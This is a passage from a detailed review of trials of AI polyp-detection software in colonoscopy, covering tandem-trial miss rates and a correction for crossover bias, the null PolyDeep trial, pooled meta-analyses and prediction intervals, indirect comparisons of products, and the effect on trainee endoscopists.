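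The Sichuan counts follow from the published percentages and confidence intervals. The difference was statistically significant in every trial. CADeT-CS shows the advantage of counting misses. Its first-pass ADR was 50.4% with the software and 43.6% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 223 patients, but the same patients were enough to show a fall in AMR.

Wallace and colleagues also counted false-negative patients, in whom the first examination found nothing and the second found at least one lesion. The rate was 6.8% (3 of 44 patients) when the first examination used GI Genius and 29.6% (13 of 44) when it did not. These patients are the most likely to be harmed by a miss, because the next colonoscopy after a clear one is usually years away.

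In the Japanese trial, experts missed 14.1% of adenomas with the software and 39.2% without it, while less experienced endoscopists missed 13.0% and 32.8%. The same person did both passes, so an adenoma overlooked twice was never counted. This makes comparisons of AMR between endoscopists of different skill unreliable, and the less experienced group's lower unassisted rate probably doesn't mean they were better at finding adenomas.

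### Mostly small and flat adenomas

Kamba and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues broke their results down by type of lesion:

| Adenomas | Japan, with software | Japan, without | Wallace, with software | Wallace, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm or less | 13.9% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 35.8% |
| 6–9 mm | 17.6% | 20.4% | – | – |
| 10 mm or more | 0% | 19.0% | – | – |
| Flat | 13.4% | 45.3% | 16.8% | 45.8% |
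| Raised, without a stalk | 14.1% | 26.1% | – | – |
| Proximal colon | – | – | 18.3% | 32.5% |
| Distal colon | – | – | 10.8% | 32.1% |

Going by the Japanese percentages, 112 of the 127 adenomas missed without the software measured 5 mm or less, 11 measured 6 to 9 mm and 4 measured 10 mm or more. With the software, the corresponding numbers were 30, 9 and 0. Nearly all of the reduction was therefore in the smallest adenomas, which matches the pattern in the parallel-group trials. The fall from four missed large adenomas to none is encouraging but too small to rule out chance.

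Endoscopists missed 2 of 15 advanced adenomas without the software and none of 12 with it. Both missed adenomas measured about 20 mm and were in the ascending colon, as Kamba and colleagues show in a supplement.

The miss rate fell most for flat adenomas. In Japan, it did not fall for polyps with a stalk because nobody missed any. The result for flat adenomas is a little surprising, since systems tested on recorded video boxed flat polyps in fewer frames than raised ones. But endoscopists miss flat adenomas so often that even an imperfect detector can help them find many more, and a box needs to appear for only part of the time that the lesion is in view.

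The effect of location in the colon is less clear. Kamba and colleagues found the largest reduction in miss rate in the ascending colon, from 44.1% to 9.2%, and the reduction there was similar in the Sichuan trial, from 39.1% to 6.7%. In Wallace and colleagues' trial, the reduction was larger on the left side. Antzoulas and colleagues cite another tandem trial in which miss rates in the proximal colon did not differ significantly between the two arms (20.0% and 14.0%).

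Each trial found few sessile serrated lesions, but endoscopists missed a smaller share of them with the software. They missed 3 of 23 with it and 15 of 39 without it in Japan, and 1 of 14 compared with 8 of 19 in CADeT-CS. Kamba and colleagues counted these lesions as adenomas, unlike most other investigators. Excluding them gives miss rates of 13.8% with the software and 36.5% without it, so the definition made almost no difference to the main result.

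Finding small adenomas changes some patients' follow-up. In the Japanese trial, adenomas found on the second pass shortened or otherwise changed the recommended follow-up interval for 23.1% of patients who had the ordinary examination first, compared with 9.9% of those who had the assisted one first. These figures don't show whether the changes benefit patients.

### How the second pass exaggerates the difference

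The measured AMR depends on the quality of both examinations, because a better second examination finds more of the adenomas that the first missed. In these trials, patients examined first without the software were re-examined with it, and those examined first with the software were re-examined without it.

Suppose each arm has 100 adenomas, an unassisted pass misses 30% of those it could find, and an assisted pass misses 15%.

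- **Unassisted first:** the endoscopist finds 70 adenomas, then finds 85% of the remaining 30 with the software, or 25.5. The measured AMR is 25.5 ÷ 95.5, or 26.7%.
- **Assisted first:** the endoscopist finds 85 adenomas, then finds 70% of the remaining 15 without the software, or 10.5. The measured AMR is 10.5 ÷ 95.5, or 11.0%.

Both measured rates are too low, but the assisted rate is too low by a larger proportion, so the measured ratio is 2.4 instead of the true 2.

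If the two passes miss adenomas independently, the measured rates are enough to recover the true ones:

**Corrected miss rate with software = AMR with software ÷ (1 − AMR without software)**

**Corrected miss rate without software = AMR without software ÷ (1 − AMR with software)**

In the example, 11.0% divided by 0.733 gives 15%, and 26.7% divided by 0.890 gives 30%. Applying the same correction to the four trials produces these estimates:

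| Trial | Measured AMR, without and with | Ratio | Corrected miss rate, without and with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | 40.0%, 13.9% | 2.9 | 46.5%, 23.1% | 2.0 |
| Japan | 36.7%, 13.8% | 2.7 | 42.6%, 21.8% | 2.0 |
| Wallace and colleagues | 32.4%, 15.5% | 2.1 | 38.3%, 22.8% | 1.7 |
| CADeT-CS | 31.3%, 20.1% | 1.6 | 39.1%, 29.3% | 1.3 |

The software still reduces misses in every trial, but by a quarter to a half instead of a third to two thirds. Endoscopists who use it miss 22% to 29% of adenomas, rather than the headline 14% to 20%.

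Even the corrected figures are probably too favourable, because some adenomas stay hidden on both passes and misses are therefore not independent. Suppose that 20 of the 100 adenomas stay hidden and that the earlier miss rates of 30% and 15% apply to the other 80. The unassisted pass then misses 44 adenomas and the assisted pass misses 32, a ratio of only about 1.4. The measured AMRs are still 26.7% and 11.0%, because adenomas missed on both passes are in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

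The relative gain in first-pass detection stays the same throughout. In the original example, the software raises the number of adenomas found on a first pass from 70 to 85, a gain of 21%. The measured AMRs imply first-pass detection of 73.3% and 89.0%, also a gain of 21%. With 20 adenomas hidden, the numbers found are 56 and 68, and the gain is again 21%. The ratio of adenomas *found* is therefore safer to take from a tandem trial than the ratio of adenomas *missed*.

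The first passes alone can be used to check that gain, because they form an ordinary randomised comparison. Across the four trials, endoscopists found about 1.22 adenomas per patient with the software and 0.96 without it, a gain of 27%. The combined miss rates imply a similar gain of 30%. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which adenomas per colonoscopy rose by 26%, from 0.78 to 0.98. The tandem and parallel-group trials therefore show much the same benefit, even though "misses cut by more than half" sounds far larger.

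### Knowing that a second look is coming

The agreement is weaker in individual trials. Based on the miss rates in the Japanese trial, the software should have raised the number of adenomas found on the first pass by 36%, but the actual gain was 13%. Over both passes, endoscopists found 2.00 adenomas per patient when the ordinary examination came first and 1.65 when the assisted one came first. If misses on the two passes were independent, the order shouldn't affect the total.

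The unassisted-first arm may have had more adenomas by chance. Alternatively, endoscopists may have searched less carefully on an unassisted second pass, after an assisted first pass. They spent an average of 404 seconds on it, compared with 431 seconds on an assisted second pass, a statistically significant difference. A less careful second pass would find fewer of the adenomas missed with the software, making its miss rate look lower than it was.

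Endoscopists may also behave differently on the first pass, knowing they will get another chance. If they relax equally in both arms, both miss rates rise and the comparison stays fair. If they relax more when the second examination will use the software, the ordinary examination looks worse than it would in a clinic. None of the four trials blinded the endoscopist during the examination, so this effect can't be ruled out. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, a review, adds that endoscopists may learn from the first examination and change their behaviour in the second.

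These problems also affect trials of other technologies. Kamba and colleagues acknowledge that AMR may make new technology in general look better than it is, and they cite an analysis of imaging techniques and mechanical devices in which tandem trials gave positive results more often than parallel-group trials did. Longer inspection, at least, doesn't explain the Japanese result, because first passes took an average of 434 seconds with the software and 449 seconds without it.

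### PolyDeep, a trial with no reduction

Davila-Piñón, Díez Martín and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System*, used the same crossed design but got a different result. They tested their own system at three university hospitals in north-western Spain between May and November 2023. All patients had either a positive faecal immunochemical test (FIT) or a history of advanced adenomas. They randomised 260 people and analysed 240, of whom 123 had the assisted examination first and 117 the ordinary one.

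All 20 endoscopists worked in the regional screening programme. The trial required only a year of experience and more than 300 colonoscopies for someone to count as an expert, but most of the 20 had an ADR above 60%.

AMR was 21.3% with PolyDeep (50 of 235 adenomas) and 18.1% without it (38 of 210). The first passes tell the same story, with 1.50 adenomas per patient with the software and 1.47 without it. No type of lesion showed a significant difference:

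| Lesions | Miss rate with PolyDeep | Miss rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Adenomas | 21.3% | 18.1% |
| Serrated lesions | 23.4% | 25.6% |
| Advanced adenomas | 5.1% (2 of 39) | 4.8% (2 of 42) |
| Advanced serrated lesions | 13.6% (3 of 22) | 35.7% (5 of 14) |
| Polyps under 5 mm | 25.5% | 24.1% |
| Polyps of 5 mm or more | 15.2% | 11.4% |
| Polyps in the proximal colon | 19.3% | 18.5% |
| Polyps in the distal colon | 24.7% | 22.8% |

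Analyzing the patients by reason for colonoscopy didn't show a benefit either. Among patients with a positive FIT, AMR was 20.4% with PolyDeep and 14.9% without it, and among those under follow-up it was 24.1% with PolyDeep and 25.8% without it. Only the result for advanced serrated lesions looks promising, and it is based on eight missed lesions.

The trial was about as large as CADeT-CS and contained more adenomas. Based on its counts, the AMR was 3.2 percentage points higher with the software than with the ordinary examination (95% confidence interval, 4.2 points lower to 10.6 points higher). This interval excludes the 10-point reduction that the investigators had planned for. It should be somewhat wider, because it treats adenomas in the same patient as independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between this result and the other four.

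Davila-Piñón and colleagues think that skill may be the main reason. Their unassisted AMR of 18.1% is close to half the 34% that Jahn and colleagues found in pooled data, so the software had fewer missed adenomas to find. The design partly explains the low figure, because misses are counted only if the assisted second pass finds them, and a detector that adds nothing will expose fewer. This effect is small, however. With a true unassisted miss rate of 30%, the measured AMR would be 23% if the software made no difference and 26.7% if it halved the misses, so the Spanish endoscopists probably did miss fewer adenomas than those in the other trials.

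Skill isn't a complete explanation. Experts in Japan benefited as much as their less experienced colleagues, and the three endoscopists in Sichuan were experienced too. By the correction above, the Spanish endoscopists missed about 23% of adenomas when unassisted, so they had plenty of room to improve.

The software may have been weaker. PolyDeep uses YOLOv3, an object-detection network that newer versions had already surpassed when the trial began, and Davila-Piñón and colleagues raise this as a possible limitation. But the Japanese prototype used a modified version of the same network and performed very well, so the choice of network can't be the only problem. Differences in training data could matter more. Davila-Piñón and colleagues also suggest that the many tiny polyps may have hurt PolyDeep's results, which is hard to accept because the other systems made their largest gains on those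 polyps.

Other explanations concern the endoscopists. They had no training or practice cases with PolyDeep before the trial. The boxes may have distracted them, and they may have been tired from doing double examinations within a normal working day. Davila-Piñón and colleagues also suggest that a sense of competition with the technology led endoscopists to find fewer lesions while it was on. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations, and fatigue would have affected both arms.

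The larger Spanish trial of GI Genius in FIT-positive patients, which shared several investigators with the PolyDeep trial, found no gain in advanced lesions and an ADR only 2.2 points higher with the software. Two different products therefore had little effect when used by similar endoscopists, which makes it less likely that PolyDeep's software alone explains its trial's result. A comparison of PolyDeep and GI Genius by the same endoscopists would help show how much the software matters.

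### Pooled miss rates

Pooled analyses of the tandem trials agree closely with one another:

- The analysis of 44 trials described in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* found an AMR of 16.1% with assistance and 35.3% without it in its tandem trials (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.60).
- Maida, Marasco and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted colonoscopy on adenoma and polyp miss rate*, pooled six trials with 1,718 patients and found a risk ratio of 0.46 (0.38 to 0.55).
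- Wang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for reducing missed detection of adenomas and polyps in colonoscopy*, pooled five trials with 1,624 patients and found rates of 15.9% and 35.9%.

These analyses draw on many of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The crossed design also exaggerates their estimates of the reduction in misses. Correcting the miss rates from Wang, Gao and Wu for this gives about 25% with the software and 43% without it, a reduction of roughly 42% instead of 56%.

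Wang, Gao and Wu's five trials are the four above plus a Chinese trial of EndoAngel in 456 patients. That trial combined CADe with a second program that monitors the quality of the examination, so it can't isolate the effect of CADe. Subtracting the other four trials from the pooled totals leaves an AMR of 18.8% with the combination and 43.7% without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, another meta-analysis, describes this trial and a Japanese one in which trainees did the first pass. The Japanese trial tested CAD EYE and, according to Davila-Piñón and colleagues, had an expert do the second pass. AMR was again lower with the software. An expert can find adenomas that a trainee would miss on both passes.

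The pooled results by size match those of the individual trials. Wang, Gao and Wu found a clear reduction in the miss rate for adenomas of 5 mm or less (odds ratio 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.50), but not for those of 6 to 9 mm (0.67, 0.28 to 1.62) or 10 mm or more (0.21, 0.04 to 1.07). These data came from only two trials, so the last two results are inconclusive.

For advanced adenomas, the reviews' estimates differ on whether the software reduces or increases misses. Wang, Gao and Wu report that endoscopists missed 7 of 47 with the software and 27 of 58 without it, an odds ratio of 0.35 (0.07 to 1.69). Maida and colleagues report a risk ratio of 1.28 (0.34 to 4.83), which would mean slightly more misses with the software. The unassisted miss rate in Wang, Gao and Wu, 47%, is also more than double the 21% that Jahn and colleagues found for advanced adenomas, so it may reflect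 differences in how the trials defined or counted them. The tandem trials are too small to settle the question, and the Spanish trial of more than 3,000 people remains much better evidence.

The evidence on serrated lesions is somewhat better. Wang, Gao and Wu found that endoscopists missed 4 of 48 with the software and 26 of 65 without it. Maida and colleagues found a significant reduction only when they restricted the analysis to screening and follow-up patients (risk ratio 0.28, 0.11 to 0.70).

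Pooling also hides differences between products. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* analysed each system separately and found risk ratios for AMR of 0.43 to 0.66 across five of them. Four of the five ratios were statistically significant, but each system had only one to three tandem trials, too few to rank the products.

PolyDeep's results came out after Maida and colleagues and Wang, Gao and Wu had searched the literature for their pooled analyses. Adding its counts to the totals from Wang, Gao and Wu changes the crude miss rates to 17.0% with assistance and 32.7% without it. The implied gain in adenomas found on a single examination falls from about 31% to 23%. One trial of 240 patients can change the pooled estimate this much because there are few tandem trials, and another null result would lower it further.

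## The trials pooled: lesion type, device and operator experience

In the pooled randomised trials of computer-aided detection (CADe), endoscopists using the software found an adenoma in about 8 more patients out of every 100. The extra adenomas were mostly small, and results varied so much between trials that a hospital adopting a system could gain far more than the average, or nothing. The pooled data can't yet show which system is best, and they give only limited support to the popular idea that the software mainly helps endoscopists who find few adenomas on their own.

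### The average gain

A meta-analysis averages the results of separate trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan and Repici, 2023) pooled 21 trials. Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) searched a year later and found 44, as the American College of Physicians' *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) reports. The review behind the 2025 American guideline also covered 44 trials, according to Patient Care Online's *AGA issues guideline on AI technology in colonoscopy* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy* lists several smaller meta-analyses from 2021 and 2022, including one in which Hassan and colleagues pooled five early trials.

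| Meta-analysis | Trials | Patients | ADR without | ADR with | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and colleagues, 2021 | 5 | 4,354 | – | – | 1.44 (1.27–1.62) |
| Hassan and Repici, 2023 | 21 | 18,232 | 35.9% | 44.0% | 1.24 (1.16–1.33) |
| Soleymanjahi and colleagues, 2024 | 44 | 36,201 | 36.7% | 44.7% | 1.21 (1.15–1.28) |
| American guideline review, 2025 | 44 | over 30,000 | 37.4% | 44.8% | 1.22 |

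The relative gain in the adenoma detection rate (ADR) has halved since 2021, as the pooled analyses added larger trials from more ordinary hospitals. It has been stable since 2023, though the last two rows count nearly the same evidence twice. The Hospitalist describes the guideline review as a collaboration with the BMJ's guideline programme, and the European position statement that draws on that programme cites Soleymanjahi and colleagues as its review of the trials.

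Patient Care Online gives the guideline review's absolute increase as 8%, although the two rates differ by 7.4 percentage points. The 8% figure probably comes from applying the risk ratio to the unassisted rate, since 22% of 37.4% is 8.2%.

Unpublished trials could lower the average. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England, commissioned its own review of the evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2025) counts at least 16 trials completed by 2022 that apparently still hadn't been published in January 2025. If those 16 were of average size and found no effect, adding them to the 44 would cut the relative gain from 21% to about 15%. That assumption is pessimistic. When null results are missing, small trials often show different results from large ones, and Shinozaki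 and colleagues found no marked difference between the two.

Hassan and Repici rated the evidence on ADR as low-certainty on the GRADE scale, which runs from very low to high. Endoscopists in nearly all the trials knew when the software was on, and pooling 44 unblinded trials does not fix that problem.

### What the average means for the next hospital

The trials' results differ by more than chance would explain, which statisticians call heterogeneity. The usual measure is I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't account for. When I² is high, the true effect seems to be larger in some settings than in others, so the pooled average is a poor guide to the effect in any one setting.

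A confidence interval shows how precisely the trials have measured the *average* effect. A prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably fall:

**95% prediction interval = average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)**

SE is the standard error of the average, τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of trials. The calculation uses the logarithm of the risk ratio. A confidence interval uses SE alone, so it narrows as trials accumulate. The prediction interval also includes τ, which sets a minimum width however many trials there are.

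In the 11 trials of GI Genius listed by Shinozaki and colleagues, for example, risk ratios range from 0.89, in people with Lynch syndrome, to 1.85, in a small trial at one German centre. A standard random-effects calculation from the published counts gives an average risk ratio of 1.15 (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.23) and an I² of about 65%. The prediction interval is 0.94 to 1.41 (τ = 0.083, SE = 0.034, t = 2.26).

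For a hospital where endoscopists find adenomas in 35% of patients, the average effect would raise ADR to about 40%. The confidence interval for that average is 38% to 43%, but the prediction interval for the hospital itself is 33% to 49%. Roughly one in thirteen new settings would see no true gain, or a loss. These estimates also assume that the hospital resembles the trials, whose endoscopists had volunteered and knew that their detections were being counted.

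The wide interval also means we would expect the true effect to be close to zero in some clinics, so the trials that found almost no effect don't need a special explanation. We can't tell from the interval which clinics these will be, because the pooled reports give little information about how endoscopists differed in their responses to the boxes.

### Small, advanced and serrated lesions

In the 2021 analysis of five trials, endoscopists with the software found 1.69 times as many adenomas of 5 mm or less, 1.44 times as many of 6 to 10 mm and 1.46 times as many above 10 mm, though the confidence interval for the largest adenomas, 1.04 to 2.06, only just excluded no effect. Adenomas of 5 mm or less are far more common than larger ones, so they made up most of the additional finds. In another 2021 meta-analysis, of seven trials, endoscopists found significantly fewer advanced adenomas with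 the software (odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.97), so early results for the lesions that matter most were inconsistent.

Evidence on adenomas of 6 to 9 mm is still limited. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) concludes that the software may help more with polyps under 10 mm than with those of 10 mm or more, but calls the evidence inconsistent.

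Soleymanjahi and colleagues give two results for advanced neoplasia. The number found per colonoscopy was 0.16 with the software and 0.15 without it, a difference of 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.02). The share of patients with at least one was 12.7% with the software and 11.5% without it (risk ratio 1.16, 1.02 to 1.32). The results are compatible because both amount to about one more per 100 colonoscopies, although only the second is statistically significant.

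The risk ratio of 1.16 may slightly overstate the effect. Dividing 12.7 by 11.5 gives 1.10, and the pooled figure is probably higher because random-effects averages give small trials more weight than their patient numbers would. The abstract, as reproduced by the Institut national du cancer, lists 9,746 patients in the control group for this outcome, so the result includes only about half of the patients in the 44 trials.

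NICE's reviewers analysed each product separately and, following their protocol, didn't combine the results. The last row of this table combines the published estimates, weighted by their precision, on the assumption that all the systems have the same effect.

| System | Risk ratio, advanced adenomas | Risk ratio, sessile serrated lesions |
|---|---|---|
| CAD EYE | 1.18 (0.98–1.44) | 1.20 (0.91–1.59) |
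| ENDO-AID | 1.12 (0.86–1.45) | 1.39 (0.95–2.03) |
| GI Genius | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) | 1.27 (0.97–1.66) |
| ENDOANGEL | 1.35 (0.64–2.82) | – |
| Discovery | – | 1.51 (0.99–2.32) |
| MAGENTIQ-COLO | – | 1.56 (0.87–2.79) |
| Combined | 1.03 (0.96–1.11) | 1.31 (1.13–1.53) |

The combined estimate for advanced adenomas is close to no effect. More than three quarters of its weight comes from GI Genius, so it is weaker evidence about the other products. Within GI Genius, the results still differ sharply by lesion type, because three of its trials found a risk ratio of 1.31 (1.17 to 1.45) for non-advanced adenomas.

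The evidence on sessile serrated lesions is more encouraging than NICE's conclusion suggests. The committee judged it insufficient, and none of the five results is statistically significant on its own, but all five point the same way and together would be hard to attribute to chance. Shinozaki and colleagues, who had more trials, found significant gains for ENDO-AID (1.36, 1.03 to 1.79) and GI Genius (1.25, 1.08 to 1.46). Doubts remain because the endoscopists knew the software was on and because pathologists have difficulty classifying these lesions consistently. The table leaves out two systems whose trials found only two and four serrated lesions in total, and products whose figures NICE kept confidential.

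Shahnaz Sultan, who co-wrote the American guideline, complained that the software is "detecting easy-to-detect lesions" (Patient Care Online, 2025). This criticism is fair for advanced adenomas but less fair for small, flat ones, because endoscopists miss those most often.

### Harmless polyps and extra minutes

In the 21 trials that Hassan and Repici pooled, endoscopists removed 0.52 non-neoplastic (mostly harmless) polyps per colonoscopy with the software and 0.34 without it, a difference of 18 per 100 colonoscopies (11 to 26). Soleymanjahi and colleagues found nearly the same increase, almost 2 per 10 colonoscopies.

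Endoscopists also found 22 more adenomas per 100 colonoscopies with the software, so they remove nearly one extra harmless polyp for every extra adenoma. The ratio is lower in ordinary colonoscopy. Based on the control arms of the two reviews, endoscopists remove about 34 harmless polyps for every 78 adenomas they find, or fewer than one for every two. The extra polyps found with the software are therefore less valuable, on average, than those endoscopists find without it.

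*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, the European position statement, reports that 34.0% of patients had at least one non-neoplastic polyp with the software, compared with 28.8% without it. Some trials found much larger increases. Among trainees in Hong Kong, the rate of non-neoplastic removals was 52.1% with the software and 35.0% without it, perhaps because beginners are less confident about leaving alone a polyp that the software has marked.

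Longer withdrawal is a smaller drawback. The European statement gives an average withdrawal time of 10.33 minutes with the software and 9.68 without it, and the pooled difference within trials is 0.53 minutes (0.30 to 0.77). Hassan and Repici found a difference of 0.47 minutes. Ten colonoscopies would take about five minutes longer in total, and much of that time would probably be spent removing the extra polyps.

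### Ranking systems that trials haven't compared

Hospitals want to know which product to buy, but investigators have nearly always tested one system against ordinary colonoscopy and hardly ever against another system. A network meta-analysis can be used to compare systems indirectly. If systems A and B have each been tested against ordinary colonoscopy, dividing A's risk ratio by B's estimates A's effect relative to B's.

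Shinozaki and colleagues built the larger of two such networks from 2026, covering 48 trials, 38,986 patients and 16 systems. Ten of the systems had a significantly higher ADR than ordinary colonoscopy. The risk ratios for the three best-studied products were 1.26 for ENDO-AID, 1.18 for CAD EYE and 1.15 for GI Genius. Confidence in these ratios is rated as moderate in the abstract but high in the results section.

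The widest gap among the three devices, between ENDO-AID and GI Genius, could easily be due to chance. Dividing 1.26 by 1.15 gives 1.10, an apparent 10% advantage for ENDO-AID, but an indirect comparison combines the uncertainty of both estimates, and the interval runs from about 0.97 to 1.23.

The interval also depends on transitivity, the assumption that the two sets of trials were alike in everything that affects the gain. They don't look very alike. Four of the five ENDO-AID trials took place at a single centre, and one of them tested only trainees. Seven of the 11 GI Genius trials involved several centres. When Shinozaki and colleagues excluded the single-centre trials, only GI Genius had a significant gain. When they instead excluded the 29 trials in which an author had some tie to a manufacturer, including borrowed equipment, only CAD EYE and GI Genius did.

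Head-to-head trials of A and B would create a closed loop in the network, and investigators could then check the indirect result against the direct one. Both networks are star-shaped, with ordinary colonoscopy in the middle and no loops, so nobody can test the assumption this way.

The top of the ranking is the least reliable part. AQCS has the highest risk ratio in the larger network, 1.75, but that figure comes from one trial in which endoscopists without AQCS found adenomas in only 17% of patients. Shinozaki and colleagues apply the ratio to patients with a baseline ADR of 50% and obtain an impossible upper limit of 1,240 patients with adenomas per 1,000. A ratio measured where detection is low evidently can't be applied where it is high.

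The network also lists one company's software as two products. The first Sichuan trial, which used Wision AI's detector, appears under the name of its network design, SegNet, with a risk ratio of 1.43. Five later trials of the company's EndoScreener give a risk ratio of 1.21. The gap more likely comes from differences between the trials than from the quality of the software, though a reader of the ranking would take the two entries for rival products.

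Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection systems for adenomas during colonoscopy*, built the smaller network, which covered 21 trials, 19,006 participants and nine systems. They excluded trials that combined the software with enhanced imaging or with devices on the tip of the colonoscope, so that these wouldn't inflate the effect. They also analysed trials separately according to whether the investigators had counted everyone randomised, which left fewer trials in each comparison. ENDO-AID again did well, with a ratio of 1.27, but all three of its trials were also in the larger network, so the two results aren't independent. The effect of GI Genius wasn't statistically significant. AQCS had a ratio of 1.44, based on one trial, and the larger network used a different one.

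No system in the smaller network significantly raised detection of advanced adenomas or sessile serrated lesions, but the intervals are too wide to support firm conclusions (0.43 to 2.87 for serrated lesions with ENDO-AID). Fan and colleagues also report from this network that ENDO-AID found 1.53 more adenomas per colonoscopy than ordinary examination. This looks like an error, possibly a ratio printed as a difference, because it is about seven times the gain in Soleymanjahi and colleagues' pooled trials.

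Technical design doesn't give a clear way to rank the devices either. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports a particularly notable gain for systems based on YOLO, the network family behind PolyDeep, but Soleymanjahi and colleagues concluded that performance didn't differ between network designs. Compatibility, false alerts in a hospital's own recordings, and price are better grounds for choosing a device. NICE lists an upfront cost of £29,916 for ENDO-AID with one year of maintenance, and £42,000 for GI Genius with three years.

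### Trainees and less experienced endoscopists

Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, published in October 2026. The trials covered a wide range of experience, from novices to independent practitioners:

| Trial | System | Endoscopists | Previous colonoscopies | Patients | ADR without | ADR with | Risk ratio |
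|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao, China, 2024 | EndoAngel | 8 | 20 supervised | 456 | 16.2% | 20.7% | 1.28 (0.87–1.89) |
| Yamaguchi, Japan, 2023 | CAD EYE | 6 | 0–20 | 231 | 61.0% | 58.4% | 0.96 (0.77–1.18) |
| Lau, Hong Kong, 2024 | ENDO-AID | 22 | under 500 | 766 | 44.5% | 57.5% | 1.29 (1.12–1.49) |
| Chang, United States, 2026 | GI Genius | 16 | medians of 84 to 468 by year of training | 1,045 | 35.0% | 40.5% | 1.16 (0.99–1.36) |
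| Repici, Italy and Switzerland, 2022 | GI Genius | 10 | under 2,000 | 660 | 44.5% | 53.3% | 1.20 (1.02–1.40) |

Repici's 2022 trial followed up the Italian trial of experts. Its ten endoscopists were less experienced than those experts but weren't trainees, since they already did screening colonoscopies without supervision. Lau's trial is the only one of the five that Altal and colleagues judged at low risk of bias. Its 22 junior endoscopists included surgeons in training as well as gastroenterologists, and all had instruction in using the software beforehand.

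*Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* (Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues, 2023) reports a tandem trial in which trainees missed 25.6% of adenomas with the software and 38.6% without it. Unexpectedly, ADR was slightly lower with the software. Experts did the second examination without the software in both groups, so the comparison of miss rates largely avoids the exaggeration in trials that switch the software on and off between passes. Both results are possible in a small trial where many patients had come after a positive stool test, since a trainee can miss several adenomas in such a patient and still find one.

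In Yao's trial, which combined detection with quality monitoring, novices using the software missed 18.8% of adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* reports a miss rate of 27.0% for experts without it, but the difference could be due to chance. The two 2026 meta-analyses differ on how many of Yao's 229 control patients had an adenoma found. Altal and colleagues count 37, and Shinozaki and colleagues count 48. The higher count would remove the gain in that trial, but would lower the pooled risk ratio only from 1.17 to about 1.15.

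That pooled ratio of 1.17 (1.07 to 1.29) corresponds to 6.9 more patients with a detected adenoma per 100, or one more for every 15 colonoscopies. Its prediction interval is 0.95 to 1.46, so a similar training programme could have no benefit. Certainty ratings depend on who makes them. Altal and colleagues rate the certainty here as moderate, one step above the rating Hassan and Repici gave a much larger set of trials with the same blinding problem.

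The gain was larger in the right-hand colon, where endoscopists found an adenoma in 35.5% of patients with the software and 25.3% without it (risk ratio 1.31, 1.14 to 1.50). Only three trials contributed, and a more cautious method for small numbers of trials gives an interval of 0.96 to 1.77. For advanced adenomas, the ratio was 0.97 (0.73 to 1.29), and the evidence was of very low certainty.

Leaving out Repici's independent practitioners hardly changes the main result (1.16, 1.01 to 1.33). Altal and colleagues call this analysis prespecified in one place and a later addition in another, but the inconsistency matters little because the analysis agrees with the main result.

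Chang's American trial randomised procedure rooms and days, so a fellow's patients on a given day all had the same kind of examination. Patients grouped this way provide less information than patients randomised individually, and the trial's 1,045 patients were equivalent to about 400 randomised individually. Allowing for the grouping, the trial report gives a gain of 5.5 percentage points, with an interval of −4.3 to 15.3. Treating all the patients as independent would narrow the interval to about −0.6 to 11.6, and the narrower risk-ratio interval in the table matches that treatment.

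### Whether weak detectors gain the most

If good endoscopists have less room to improve, assistance should mainly help those with low detection rates. The opposing argument is that even experts miss polyps in plain view, and that they may be better than others at judging which alerts deserve attention.

Trials of trainees are a poor test of whether the software helps weak detectors more, because inexperienced endoscopists aren't necessarily weak detectors. Without the software, the endoscopists in Lau's and Repici's trials had an ADR of 44.5%, and Yamaguchi's near-beginners reached 61%. Both rates are well above the American minimum of 35%, largely because of the patients they examined. The pooled ratio for these trials is slightly lower than the ratio for all trials (1.17 compared with 1.21), but it should be higher if inexperience made the software much more useful.

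Baseline ADR is a more direct measure. Sorting Shinozaki and colleagues' 48 trials by the ADR in their control arms, and adding up the patients, gives this pattern:

| ADR in the control arm | Trials | Patients | ADR without | ADR with | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 15 | 10,106 | 22.1% | 30.1% | 8.0 | 36% |
| 30% to 45% | 20 | 18,482 | 38.3% | 45.2% | 6.9 | 18% |
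| 45% or more | 13 | 10,398 | 55.3% | 60.1% | 4.8 | 9% |

The gain shrinks as the baseline rate rises, although the seven trials with modest or mixed results showed no such pattern among themselves. The decline is gradual in percentage points, and without the large Spanish trial the last gain would be 5.8 points. The relative gains fall much faster, mainly because the baseline rates are higher.

Even this modest slope probably overstates how much more endoscopists with low detection rates benefit. Sorting trials by their control-arm results exaggerates the benefit in the lowest group, as it did with endoscopists in the German trial. Ten of the 15 trials in that group were Chinese, and their low detection rates may be due as much to younger patients as to less skilful endoscopists. Patients in Yao's trial were about 50 years old on average, compared with about 65 in Lau's.

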